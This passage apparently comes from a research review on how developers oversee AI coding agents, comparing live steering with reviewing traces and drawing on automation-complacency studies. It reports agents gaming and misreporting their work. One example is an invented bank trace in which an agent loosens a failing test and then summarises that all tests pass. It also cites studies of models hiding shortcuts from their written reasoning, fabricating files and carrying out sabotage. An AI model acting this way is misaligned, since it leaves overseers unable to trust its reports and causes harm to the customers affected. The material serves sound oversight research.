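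The written reasoning can also become less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

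A reviewer who searched the reasoning for admissions would have concluded that the model was improving when it was getting worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the omissions. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the percentages don't describe the traces that developers read today. They show that developers can make a trace less honest by training on it, even by accident.

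Agents can also conceal their failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that ran into obstacles gave unsupported results, replaced sources they couldn't reach, or made up files. If an agent can't find a file and works from a guess, the record should still include the failed attempt to open it, but a reviewer who reads only the summary has no reason to look for that attempt.

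Some of a model's reasoning may never reach the reader. In a forum thread called *Massive Regression*, users of Google's AI Studio complained that it had begun to show summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. One user had often noticed from the full text that the model had misunderstood a request. A trace also can't include reasoning that the model never puts into words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would do some of its reasoning outside the usual step-by-step sequence.

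Evidence in a trace can be hard to find. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, collected 100 real coding sessions in which a user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. They gave eight AI models the record up to the objection and asked them to identify the decision. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.26 to 0.52 out of 1, although human reviewers had confirmed that the record contained the evidence. People might do better or worse, but they would also have to find evidence scattered across a long trace.

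### A loosened test at step 14

In another invented trace, a bank's developer asks an agent to speed up the program that calculates interest on savings accounts. The agent takes 40 steps, of which these matter most:

| Step | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal | Make the interest calculation at least twice as fast without changing the results. All tests must pass. |
| 9 | Tool call | Rewrite the daily calculation to use whole cents. |
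| 12 | Result | 1 of 212 tests failed. Expected interest: €16.44. Calculated: €16.50. Allowed difference: €0.005. |
| 13 | Reasoning | This is only a rounding difference. The test is stricter than it needs to be. |
| 14 | Tool call | Change the allowed difference in the test to €0.10. |
| 16 | Result | 212 tests passed. |
| 40 | Summary | The calculation is now four times as fast. All tests pass. |

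The test covers an account with €10,000 earning 2% a year for 30 days. The old program added up the exact daily interest of about 54.8 cents and rounded the total. The new one rounds each day's interest to 55 cents, so the customer gets 6 cents too much. Across 100,000 such accounts, the bank would overpay by €6,000 a month.

The summary is true, since all tests pass, but it omits that the agent changed one of them. Real models behave in similar ways. The research post *why do models task game* draws several of its main results from a realistic long coding task that leads models to satisfy a check without doing the work properly.

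| What someone might want to know | A person who steered the run | The trace |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a test failed before the agent changed it | Saw it fail | Step 12 |
| The old and new limits | May remember them | Steps 12 and 14 |
| Why the person allowed the edit | Remembers | Missing, unless the person typed a reason |
| Why the agent changed the test | Knows only the reason it wrote | Gives only the reason it wrote |
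| Why a colleague once set the limit at half a cent | Doesn't learn this by steering | Missing |
| What happens to accounts with other balances | Doesn't learn this by steering | Missing |

Steering would have helped mainly by showing the developer the request to change the test just after the test failed, when the connection between the two was obvious. But users approve nearly all such requests, and "only a rounding difference" sounds harmless. A developer who approved the edit would also have been less likely to question it at the end.

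A reviewer can make the same connection from the trace. The goal requires that the results not change, but step 12 shows that they did, and in step 14 the agent hides the difference. The reviewer doesn't need to know anything about banking or have watched the run to see that this is wrong. A search for edits to test files would lead straight to step 14, but a reviewer who starts with the summary may never look at it.

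It is harder to see how much harm the edit could do. An account with €90 earns just under half a cent a day, which the new program rounds down to zero, so the customer loses the whole month's interest of 15 cents. The agent never tried a small balance, so neither someone who steered the run nor someone who read every step would learn this from it. A person who has worked on savings accounts might think of it at once, and could confirm it in a few minutes by running the new program.

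## How well developers judge agents' finished work

A developer who trusted the passing tests would approve the bank's new interest calculation without opening step 14. Many developers do trust passing tests. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers described four forms of oversight. They limited the agent before it started, for example by listing files it must never delete (a priori control); worked out a plan with it, splitting large tasks into small ones (co-planning); watched it as it worked (live monitoring); and checked its work afterward (post hoc review).

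The interviewed developers talked most about reviewing agents' work after it was finished, and rarely monitored agents live. Most never chose to read an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did only skimmed it. The researchers suspect this was because the developers had already split their work into small tasks, which agents finished quickly. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents generally handled shorter tasks than they do now. Live monitoring was much more common in the later survey by Wu and colleagues.

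Developers found agents' code hard to review because they had not written it, which Dhanorkar and her colleagues call cognitive distance. One developer who wanted to change a font size spent a long time working out how the code was organized. Another compared reviewing an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting. Developers also had to do another full review after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. Many of these developers had helped plan the work, so directing an agent doesn't necessarily make people as familiar with the code as writing it would.

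### Four shortcuts

To save time, the developers took four shortcuts when reviewing, and each can fail in its own way.

| Shortcut | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Judging the agent's plan instead of its work | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests don't cover the fault, or the agent has changed them |
| Skimming the code, the reasoning or the summary | The faulty step looks routine |
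| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory | The developer knows too little to notice a mistake |

One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but a newcomer to a language can't easily tell when code only looks legitimate. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the answers are right, but two agents can make the same mistake.

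Dhanorkar and her colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary because there is more material than anyone can read, and developers' use of them varied with the work. One let agents run freely on prototypes. Another read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports similar behavior among experienced developers, based on 13 observed sessions and a survey of 99 people. These developers planned carefully, supervised only a few tasks at a time and kept agents away from the most important business logic, though they didn't always read the code. Neither group of researchers measured how many faults the developers missed.

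### Seventy-one silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well developers judge an agent's finished work. Their 36 participants, most of whom rated themselves as intermediate Python programmers, completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In each task the agent wrote one function, and the researchers controlled whether that function contained a fault.

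| Condition | Agent's code | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Pass |
| Silent defect | Faulty | Pass |
| Visible failure | Faulty | Fail, with a comment explaining the problem |

The researchers required participants to run the automatic checks before handing in their work, but warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent. Everyone worked under each condition once in the first three tasks and once in the last three. Between the two rounds, the researchers showed participants the results for their first three solutions.

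Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had an outcome. Some defects were much easier to find than others.

| Purpose of the function | Silent defect | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in the same room | Also merged classes held back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from any second class they attended | 3 of 12 |
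| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading listed instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Kept a person's first listed request instead of their earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Ended up treating "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |

The hardest defect was a single comparison in the code that used "less than or equal to" where it should have used "less than". Most people would think of refunds when checking a bill, but fewer would wonder what happens when one class ends at the minute another begins. Because rates ranged from 8% to 75%, the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and it is not an estimate of how many defects developers miss in general.

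### Where the reviews went wrong

The researchers also recorded what participants did before handing in each solution, so they could find the point at which each review failed.

| How the review ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| The participant checked further, but only in general ways | 23 |
| The participant tested for a different problem | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
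| The participant recognized the defect but didn't repair it | 4 |
| The participant resolved the defect | 28 |

In the billing task, a general check might be rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. A participant who entered a cancelled charge would test a real requirement but learn nothing about refunds. A participant who entered a $50 charge and a $50 refund would see a balance of $50 instead of zero. Participants found 26 of the 28 resolved defects through targeted tests or questions like this, and the other two without one.

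When participants had evidence that revealed a defect, they recognized the defect in 30 of 35 cases and repaired it in 26 of those 30. They had more difficulty knowing what evidence to look for than interpreting it. The recognition rate somewhat overstates their skill at interpreting evidence, because people who devise the right test often already suspect what it will show.

These records help distinguish complacency from lack of skill. The six participants who ran only the required checks, despite the warning, may have been complacent. In 14 of the 43 misses, participants examined a specific requirement but chose the wrong one, misread the result or failed to repair the code, so they tried but fell short. The 23 general checks are harder to interpret. Some participants may not have known what else to test, while others may have wanted quick reassurance. One said the tasks felt low-stakes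 and not worth much effort. Those who accepted the agent's check of its own work showed signs of automation bias.

### Confident mistakes

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 cases in which they had missed a silent defect. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

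These figures measure calibration only roughly, because a five-point rating is not a probability. But they show that confidence would have helped little in deciding which work needed a second opinion. If participants had asked a colleague to check everything they rated 3 or lower, that work would have included only nine of the 43 missed defects.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. However, finding the defect may itself have made them feel more thorough. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they resolved the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time went into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that another five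 minutes would have helped those who missed it.

The researchers also tracked participants' eye movements and heart rates, but neither reliably predicted success. Typing was a more useful signal. Participants spent about 62% of the time not typing when they resolved a defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading and thinking, though some of the pauses could have been spent waiting for the agent to make a repair.

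Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found similar overconfidence among 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code stating something that should always be true at that point, such as that an account balance is a number. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If they could only answer "correct" or "incorrect", they rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions (hits) and 26% of the correct ones (false alarms). This gives a sensitivity of about 0.6, which is better than guessing but poor, and a criterion of about 0.3, which indicates a slight tendency to accept assertions.

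Explanations in plain language gave the programmers no overall benefit. The written reasoning in a trace is also a kind of explanation, so it may not help reviewers much either. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but consequential errors when they had a detailed list of an agent's steps. Developers also often fail to notice deliberate sabotage by an agent, according to *Coding With "Enemy"*.

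### Programming skill and experience with agents

Programming skill partly explains why some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* found more defects than others. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Differences in steering can't easily explain the variation, because all the participants had an agent write the code. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

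People who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were neither more thorough nor more successful than people who rarely did. Similarly, in Kessel and Wickens's joystick experiment, three days of monitoring gave students no advantage in the next three. People who delegate work to agents may seldom learn which faults they missed and so have little opportunity to improve. But a moderate benefit from experience could easily go undetected in a study of 36 people.

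The link with programming skill matters for the second premise, but it doesn't show whether developers lose that skill when they stop writing code. In the study's preliminary interviews, one person said their coding skills were getting rusty because they generated everything with AI. That is an impression rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the premise.

### Learning from missed defects

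Participants resolved 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after they had seen their results.

| Share of silent-defect cases in which participants | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Did any extra checking | 92% | 91% |
| Examined a specific requirement | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognized the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Resolved the defect | 28% | 51% |

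In the second round, participants seem to have aimed their checks better, and they made better use of the results, but they didn't check more often. After allowing for differences between the tasks, only the improvements in recognizing and resolving defects were statistically significant.

The feedback may have caused the improvement, but no group did both rounds without it. By the second round, participants had also had more practice with the interface and the agent. One participant explained that after failing a task they thought they had passed, they suspected a trap and checked more carefully. Such suspicion can also lead people to reject sound work, and Dissanayake and colleagues did not report how often participants made needless changes to correct code, so we can't calculate whether participants' sensitivity improved. Suspicion alone wouldn't have been enough to succeed, though, because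 participants had to find and repair the actual defect.

Participants nearly doubled their success rate in the second round without doing any more steering than in the first. Whatever caused the improvement, many of their first-round misses came from something they could correct without taking back control. Their confidence hardly changed, so they got better at finding defects but not noticeably better at judging whether they had found them.

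Seeing the agent fail may also have made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task the agent had done correctly came in between. That single success may have restored their trust, much as people in the 1993 complacency experiment paid less attention to automation that failed at a steady rate.

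This result is fragile. Only six people had a correct task in between, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that. The published overall success rate after a visible failure is 40%, or 14 of 35, but the successes in the two groups add up to 13. If the missing success belonged to the smaller group, making it two of 11, the difference would no longer be statistically significant on an ordinary test of the counts. It is too early to conclude that vigilance fades after one good result, but the experiment is worth repeating with more people.

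### Better results with less understanding

People can understand an agent's work less well and still hand in better work. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students solved programming problems with two kinds of AI tool. GitHub Copilot suggested code and answered questions, but the students directed the work. OpenHands, a coding agent, could edit files, run the code and fix errors by itself. The students used Copilot regularly but had never used a coding agent.

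| | Copilot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 25% | 60% |
| Student's own time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |

The agent's running time brought the total to about 28 minutes, so students saved effort rather than waiting time. Just over half said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, although the overall preference narrowly missed statistical significance. Some complained that the agent's work felt hidden. One said that Copilot's bad code and errors had helped them understand the changes, which fits Shen and Tamkin's finding that programmers learned more when they had to resolve errors themselves.

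Accepting a good agent's code unread also produces a high score, so the higher score doesn't show that the students judged the agent's work well. The researchers planted no faults, so they couldn't tell how many a student would have caught. The agent also ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is long out of date.

Checking AI-written code takes effort. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 60 people complete three Python tasks and compared working without AI with three ways of using the same language model: suggestions in the code, a chat window and structured prompts. With AI, participants worked faster, wrote more correct code and reported a lower workload. But they also had to check and repair the AI's output. The researchers measured this verification load with an index that combined failures, the time until the program first compiled, rewriting, pauses and switching. The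 index statistically accounted for part of the increase in stress and fatigue from one task to the next.

Pauses count as a burden in this index, but Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants who resolved defects spent more time not typing. Some of the effort that tires reviewers may also help them find faults. If so, an interface that reduces verification load could make reviewing more pleasant without making it better.

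AI can even add to developers' work when they only need to understand code. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that developers had a higher workload with an AI assistant than without one, regardless of the size of the code or their level of experience. The researchers attribute this to developers still having to understand the code themselves while also comparing the AI's answers with their own understanding. Fan and colleagues found a lower workload with AI, but their participants were producing code, so the two findings don't conflict.

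### Comparisons that come close

These studies show that people often miss faults in finished work, but not that they miss them because they didn't steer. To test this, researchers would have to give the same trace to people who had steered the run and people who hadn't. No published experiment appears to have done so, though four come close.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 people look for planted faults in code they had written themselves, code they had produced with an AI chatbot, and code they had never seen. On average, they found 11% more faults in their own code than in the chatbot-assisted code, and finished about 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood the code less well.

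However, writing code involves more than steering an agent does, and participants examined different programs in each condition. Participants' own code may have been simpler than the chatbot's, or written in a style they found easier to read. Comparing generated code with unseen code would be closer to comparing steering with not steering, but those programs differed too, and participants judged only the code, without a trace.

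In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. Students with the agent built more accurate games but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Because assignment was random, the tools probably caused the difference.

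But the students had to answer without looking at their code, apart from a few extracts, so the questions partly tested memory of things a reviewer could look up, such as which functions a program contains. Students with the agent did worse on three of the four types of question, but not on the type where they saw a piece of code and had to say what would happen if it changed. That type is probably the closest to finding a fault. Among the agent's users, understanding was lower for those who pasted in the task description or accepted edits automatically, though less capable students may have been more inclined to do these things.

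Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for steering in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*. They built Pista, a spreadsheet agent that pauses after each important step so the user can question or change it. Sixteen people used both Pista and a version that did the whole task without pausing and then summarized it. With Pista, they gave significantly fuller explanations of what the agent had done. The researchers concluded that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that improving review of finished work is not enough.

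Their results don't support so broad a conclusion. Participants completed 53% of the subtasks with Pista and 50% with the other version. They found 2.12 problems per session with Pista and 1.75 without it, but the researchers reported no significance test, and the count included problems that the tool had pointed out. Pista also explained each step, displayed the formulas and suggested questions. A reviewer could have all of that after the run, so we can't tell from this study whether the benefit came from steering or from a better record. One participant said they trusted Pista more and so felt less need to check thoroughly.

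Checking an agent's work along the way can save time even if the person would have recognized a mistake just as easily at the end. An early mistake can spoil everything that follows, so finding it sooner leaves less to redo. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, checking either at points along the way or only at the end. Checking along the way reduced the average completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it.

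### A test of steering

The missing experiment could randomly pair developers of similar skill. One developer in each pair would steer an agent through a task, and both would later review the trace. If the developer who steered caught a fault during the run, there would be nothing left to find in the trace. The researchers could avoid this by having the agent introduce the fault after the developer's last decision, for example while tidying up the code, so that both developers would first see it in the trace.

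Two more groups would help explain any difference. The times below are only an example.

| Group | During a 40-minute run | Time for review |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Directs the agent | 20 minutes |
| Watching | Sees the same steps live but can't intervene | 20 minutes |
| Review only | Does unrelated work | 20 minutes |
| Long review | Does unrelated work | 60 minutes |

If developers who steered did better than those who only watched, making the decisions must have helped. If those who steered did no better than developers given a long review, extra time with the record could make up for not having steered. Random assignment would keep the groups similar in expertise, and the researchers could use a programming test beforehand to check whether steering matters more to beginners than to experts. They could keep motives equal by paying everyone the same amount for each correct verdict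 and deducting money for false alarms.

Reviewers would judge a mix of faulty and sound runs, identify any faulty step and state their confidence. If each person reviewed one faulty trace, the experiment would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a fairly large rise in the hit rate, from 39% to 54%.

This design tests only the first premise, about awareness of a particular run. To test the second, researchers would have to assign some developers to steer agents and others to delegate to them for several months, then have both groups review traces of runs none of them had seen. They would also need to test everyone at the start, because developers who choose to delegate may already differ in skill from those who choose to steer.

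## What kept operators' monitoring skill up

Researchers have tested several ways to help pilots, plant operators and airport screeners keep noticing failures. A measure that helps people catch more failures may have preserved their monitoring skill, restored their awareness of the situation, or only made them check more. The distinction matters because a developer who has stopped opening traces needs a reason to open them, while one who reads every entry without recognizing the fault needs practice.

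Most of the experiments lasted no more than a few hours, which is too short for a skill to fade. They can show that a measure helped people catch more failures, but not that it preserved their skill over months or years.

### Ten minutes of manual control

The most direct remedy is to give people the task back for a while. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation. In three 30-minute sessions, participants did the same three tasks as in the 1993 complacency experiment: steering a cursor, managing fuel and supervising automated engine gauges.

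| Group | Engine gauges in the middle of the second session |
|---|---|
| Scheduled return | Everyone took over for ten minutes |
| Return when needed | Only people who had monitored poorly took over for ten minutes |
| Comparison groups | The automation kept control throughout |

All the groups caught few of the automation's failures during their first 40 minutes with it. Two groups then controlled the gauges manually for ten minutes. Once automation resumed, these groups caught significantly more of its failures during the remaining 40 minutes or so of the experiment.

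The scheduled return took up ten of the 90 minutes. Returning the task only when needed takes less time, because people who monitor well can keep monitoring. But identifying those who monitor poorly is easy in a simulator, where the researchers create the failures, and much harder in a job where nobody learns about the faults that people miss.

The manual period probably led people to check more, since they seem to have had the skill already. In the 1993 experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch caught most failures. Ten minutes is also a short time to rebuild a skill. However, participants may have relearned how the gauges behave by controlling them, as students with a joystick did in Kessel and Wickens's experiment. Eye tracking could have helped separate these explanations.

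The comparison groups also had no interruptions, so a rest, a warning or a short test might have drawn people's attention back to the gauges just as well. That would fit Casner's finding that pilots made fewer errors when they kept their minds on the flight.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Brian Hilburn later tested manual control with 24 pilots (*Automation Technology and Human Performance*, Scerbo and Mouloua, 1999). In an hour-long simulated flight, steering was difficult for the first and last 20 minutes, as in takeoff and landing, and easy in between. Some pilots had an altitude hold, which took over part of the steering.

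| Group | Busy first and last phases | Quiet middle phase |
|---|---|---|
| Well timed | Altitude hold | Ten minutes of manual control of the engine gauges |
| Badly timed | Manual control of the engine gauges | Altitude hold |
| Comparison | No change | No change |

The well-timed group caught significantly more automation failures than the other two. It kept its advantage in the last 20 minutes, after the gauges had been automated again. The pilots in this group also performed better overall on all three tasks and reported a lower workload. The badly timed group did no better than the comparison group.

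This experiment supports the 1996 result but isn't a clean replication. The well-timed group had the altitude hold during the last phase, so its pilots had more attention to spare for the gauges when the researchers tested whether the benefit lasted. Nobody had this help in 1996. The badly timed group controlled the gauges by hand in the first phase and showed no clear benefit in the second. Manual work under pressure may therefore teach people little, although with eight pilots in each group, a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

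### Automating only part of the work

Designers can leave part of a task with the person permanently instead of returning the whole task from time to time. In the box game that Endsley and Kaber used with 30 students, it mattered which part the person kept. They divided the work into monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Their ten levels of automation split these between person and computer in different ways, and five of the levels are enough to show the pattern.

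| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| Action support | Person | Person | Person and computer |
| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| Automated decision making | Person and computer | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

While the system worked, students benefited most from help carrying out their choices. They handled considerably more boxes with action support and batch processing than by hand. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that people recovered less well from a failure if the computer had fully taken over execution.

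Kaber and Endsley think the students who lined up boxes for the computer, under batch processing and automated decision making, recovered worst because they were concentrating on future boxes and ignoring the present, even when the computer had stopped. If so, they recovered badly because of where their attention was, not because they had forgotten how to play.

By contrast, when the computer selected the option, students had a lower workload and understood the situation better, but their performance improved only slightly. Their understanding improved only on questions about what the situation meant. Kaber and Endsley suggest that choosing had taken up time the students needed to look at the boxes.

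Endsley and Kiris found the opposite in their navigation experiment, where people understood less when the system made the decisions. The difference in pace may explain this. Boxes kept moving toward the center while students decided what to do, so each decision took time away from watching them. Someone reviewing a trace can stop to think without missing anything, so the navigation result is probably the better guide to how delegation affects a reviewer's understanding.

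Action support looks like the best compromise in the game, because students performed better than they did by hand and still took part in the execution. Developers who make most of the planning decisions and leave the execution to an agent are closer to batch processing, but slow recovery matters less to them because a finished run doesn't need an immediate response. The game tested recovery only during one-minute failures in ten-minute trials, so it provides little evidence about anyone's ability after months of delegation.

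Automation can improve monitoring by taking away other work. P.G.A.M. Jorna's chapter in the volume edited by Scerbo and Mouloua describes simulations in which air traffic controllers had software that detected conflicts between aircraft and proposed solutions. With it, they noticed sooner when an aircraft had failed to acknowledge an instruction. Their heart rates and pupils indicated a lower workload, yet they rated their workload as higher. But these controllers were looking for communication failures, not for mistakes by the software.

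### Meeting failures in training

People can also see the automation fail before they come to rely on it. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom was later excluded. The students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair.

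To check the aid, students had to click on individual readings, which then stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers could therefore measure how much students checked instead of inferring it from the failures they missed.

All the students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day, they practiced with the aid on ten faults. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail, but it failed for only half of the students, raising no alarm for two of their ten faults. The researchers gave these students feedback so they would know about the missed alarms.

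In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| In the test | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
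| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Accepted the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Students who experienced two missed alarms in training did much better on the first missed alarm in the test than students who had only received a warning, and the benefit lasted through nine faults that the aid handled correctly. By the second missed alarm, the warned students did almost as well, apparently because they had learned the same lesson from the first. The students had learned to find faults by hand and could do so once they looked, so the training mainly made them check more.

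The benefit did not extend to a different kind of failure. Students who had experienced missed alarms checked the diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others and were just as likely to accept the false one. Conversely, in a 2006 study by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, participants checked diagnoses more thoroughly after encountering false ones in training, but they didn't check more while the aid reported no problem.

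People can therefore become suspicious of one function of a system and keep trusting the rest. This is sensible if the functions differ in reliability, but it limits the effect of a few staged failures. A reviewer who has seen an agent loosen a test might start looking for edited tests and still overlook a wrong rule for matching orders.

Students who rejected the false diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But about a fifth of those who accepted it had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. These students needed help interpreting the readings, which a reminder to check would not have provided.

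The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, however, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two results are compatible, because staged failures are more than simple practice and they reduced the problem without removing it. They also took little effort, with only two failures in an hour of training. Covering every kind of failure would take more. The researchers tested the students on the same day, so nobody knows whether the students would have needed a refresher a month later.

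### Bursts of frequent targets

The measures so far dealt with automation that people had come to trust. Airport screeners and radiologists also face the prevalence effect, which means they are more likely to miss what they are looking for because it rarely appears. Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped people detect more of the rare targets was to give them short bursts of images in which targets were common and tell them after each image whether they had been right.

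*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which volunteers searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. The volunteers also searched ten bursts of 40 images, interspersed among the others, with targets in half and feedback on every image. They missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the common ones. But they also raised more false alarms, so the bursts had lowered their criterion for reporting a target and left their sensitivity about the same.

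For 1,000 real images containing 20 targets, people had to search another 400 images containing 200 targets, which raised their workload by 40%. Chen and Howe also note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

The results for professionals were better. In two later studies, one of baggage screeners and one of cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer, bursts both lowered the criterion and raised sensitivity. Chen and Howe suggest that whether bursts raise sensitivity depends on the images, because rarity lowers sensitivity for only some kinds of image. If so, bursts can only restore sensitivity that rarity had lowered.

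Other remedies failed. A second searcher helped little in Wolfe's experiments, because two people tended to miss the same targets. Making people search for longer did not help either. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mention that showing people which parts of the screen they hadn't looked at made no difference. In another experiment, the prevalence effect disappeared when people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, but it came back when they also had to decide whether that item was a target.

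The feedback in the bursts needs care, because feedback on ordinary work can make people more likely to miss rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion, the amount of evidence they needed before reporting a target, rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. The criterion rose more in experiments that gave feedback after every trial. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing.

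When nearly all runs are sound, telling reviewers the truth about each one might make them more reluctant to object. Bursts avoid this by giving feedback only while targets are common. The direction of the shift is much better established than its average size, which is uncertain because small studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

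### Targets scattered through the work

Bursts wear off, so planting targets throughout the work might do better. Chen and Howe compared this with double reading, in which two people examine every image and a third settles disagreements. When they planted targets, only one person examined each image first, and they spent the time saved on extra images that all contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44% for about the same workload.

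The participants, who were not radiologists, searched for a faint letter T in the first experiment. When some targets had been planted, they took much longer to decide that an image had no target, an average of 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5. They found more of the real targets but probably also raised more false alarms, and the evidence that their sensitivity improved was weak. In the second experiment, which used shapes that looked more like tumors, hits and false alarms both rose and sensitivity was about the same. Chen and Howe had hoped to arrange a clinical trial, but after these results they could not recommend one.

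The comparison was demanding because planted targets had to do better than a second person checking, so they might still help somebody who works alone. The result also shows that people adjust their criterion even when they know about the planting, since the researchers had told participants why the targets were planted.

Becker and colleagues directly compared targets presented in a burst with scattered targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched displays for a T among Ls, and 10% of the real displays contained one. Adding 50 displays with feedback to 250 real ones raised the detection of real targets, and scattering the added displays worked as well as presenting them in one burst. The result replicates the benefit of bursts, and the added displays meant 20% more work.

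A second experiment tested whether the benefit extended to other targets. Students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often they planted each letter. The more often they planted a letter, the more students improved at finding it. When they planted only one of the two, students got no better at finding the other. Their detection of it fell slightly, but the drop could easily be due to chance.

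Eye tracking in a third experiment helped explain this. Planting targets raised detection from 68% to 76%. Students looked earlier at items that resembled the letter the researchers had planted most often, so the share of targets they never looked at fell from about 18% to 12.5%. They did not look at more items before giving up.

Becker and colleagues think that sensitivity probably improved, because detection rose without more false alarms. But false alarms were so rare to begin with that an increase would be easy to miss. If students had raised false alarms on 1% of the displays without a target, a lower criterion alone could have produced the same gain in detection while raising that figure to only about 1.8%, or about one more false alarm per student.

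In a fourth experiment, planted targets helped even without feedback, but only for the letter that appeared often among them. With feedback, students also improved somewhat on the other letter. A planted target evidently changes what people expect only if they notice it, and without feedback students missed about 30% of the planted targets.

### False threats in airport luggage

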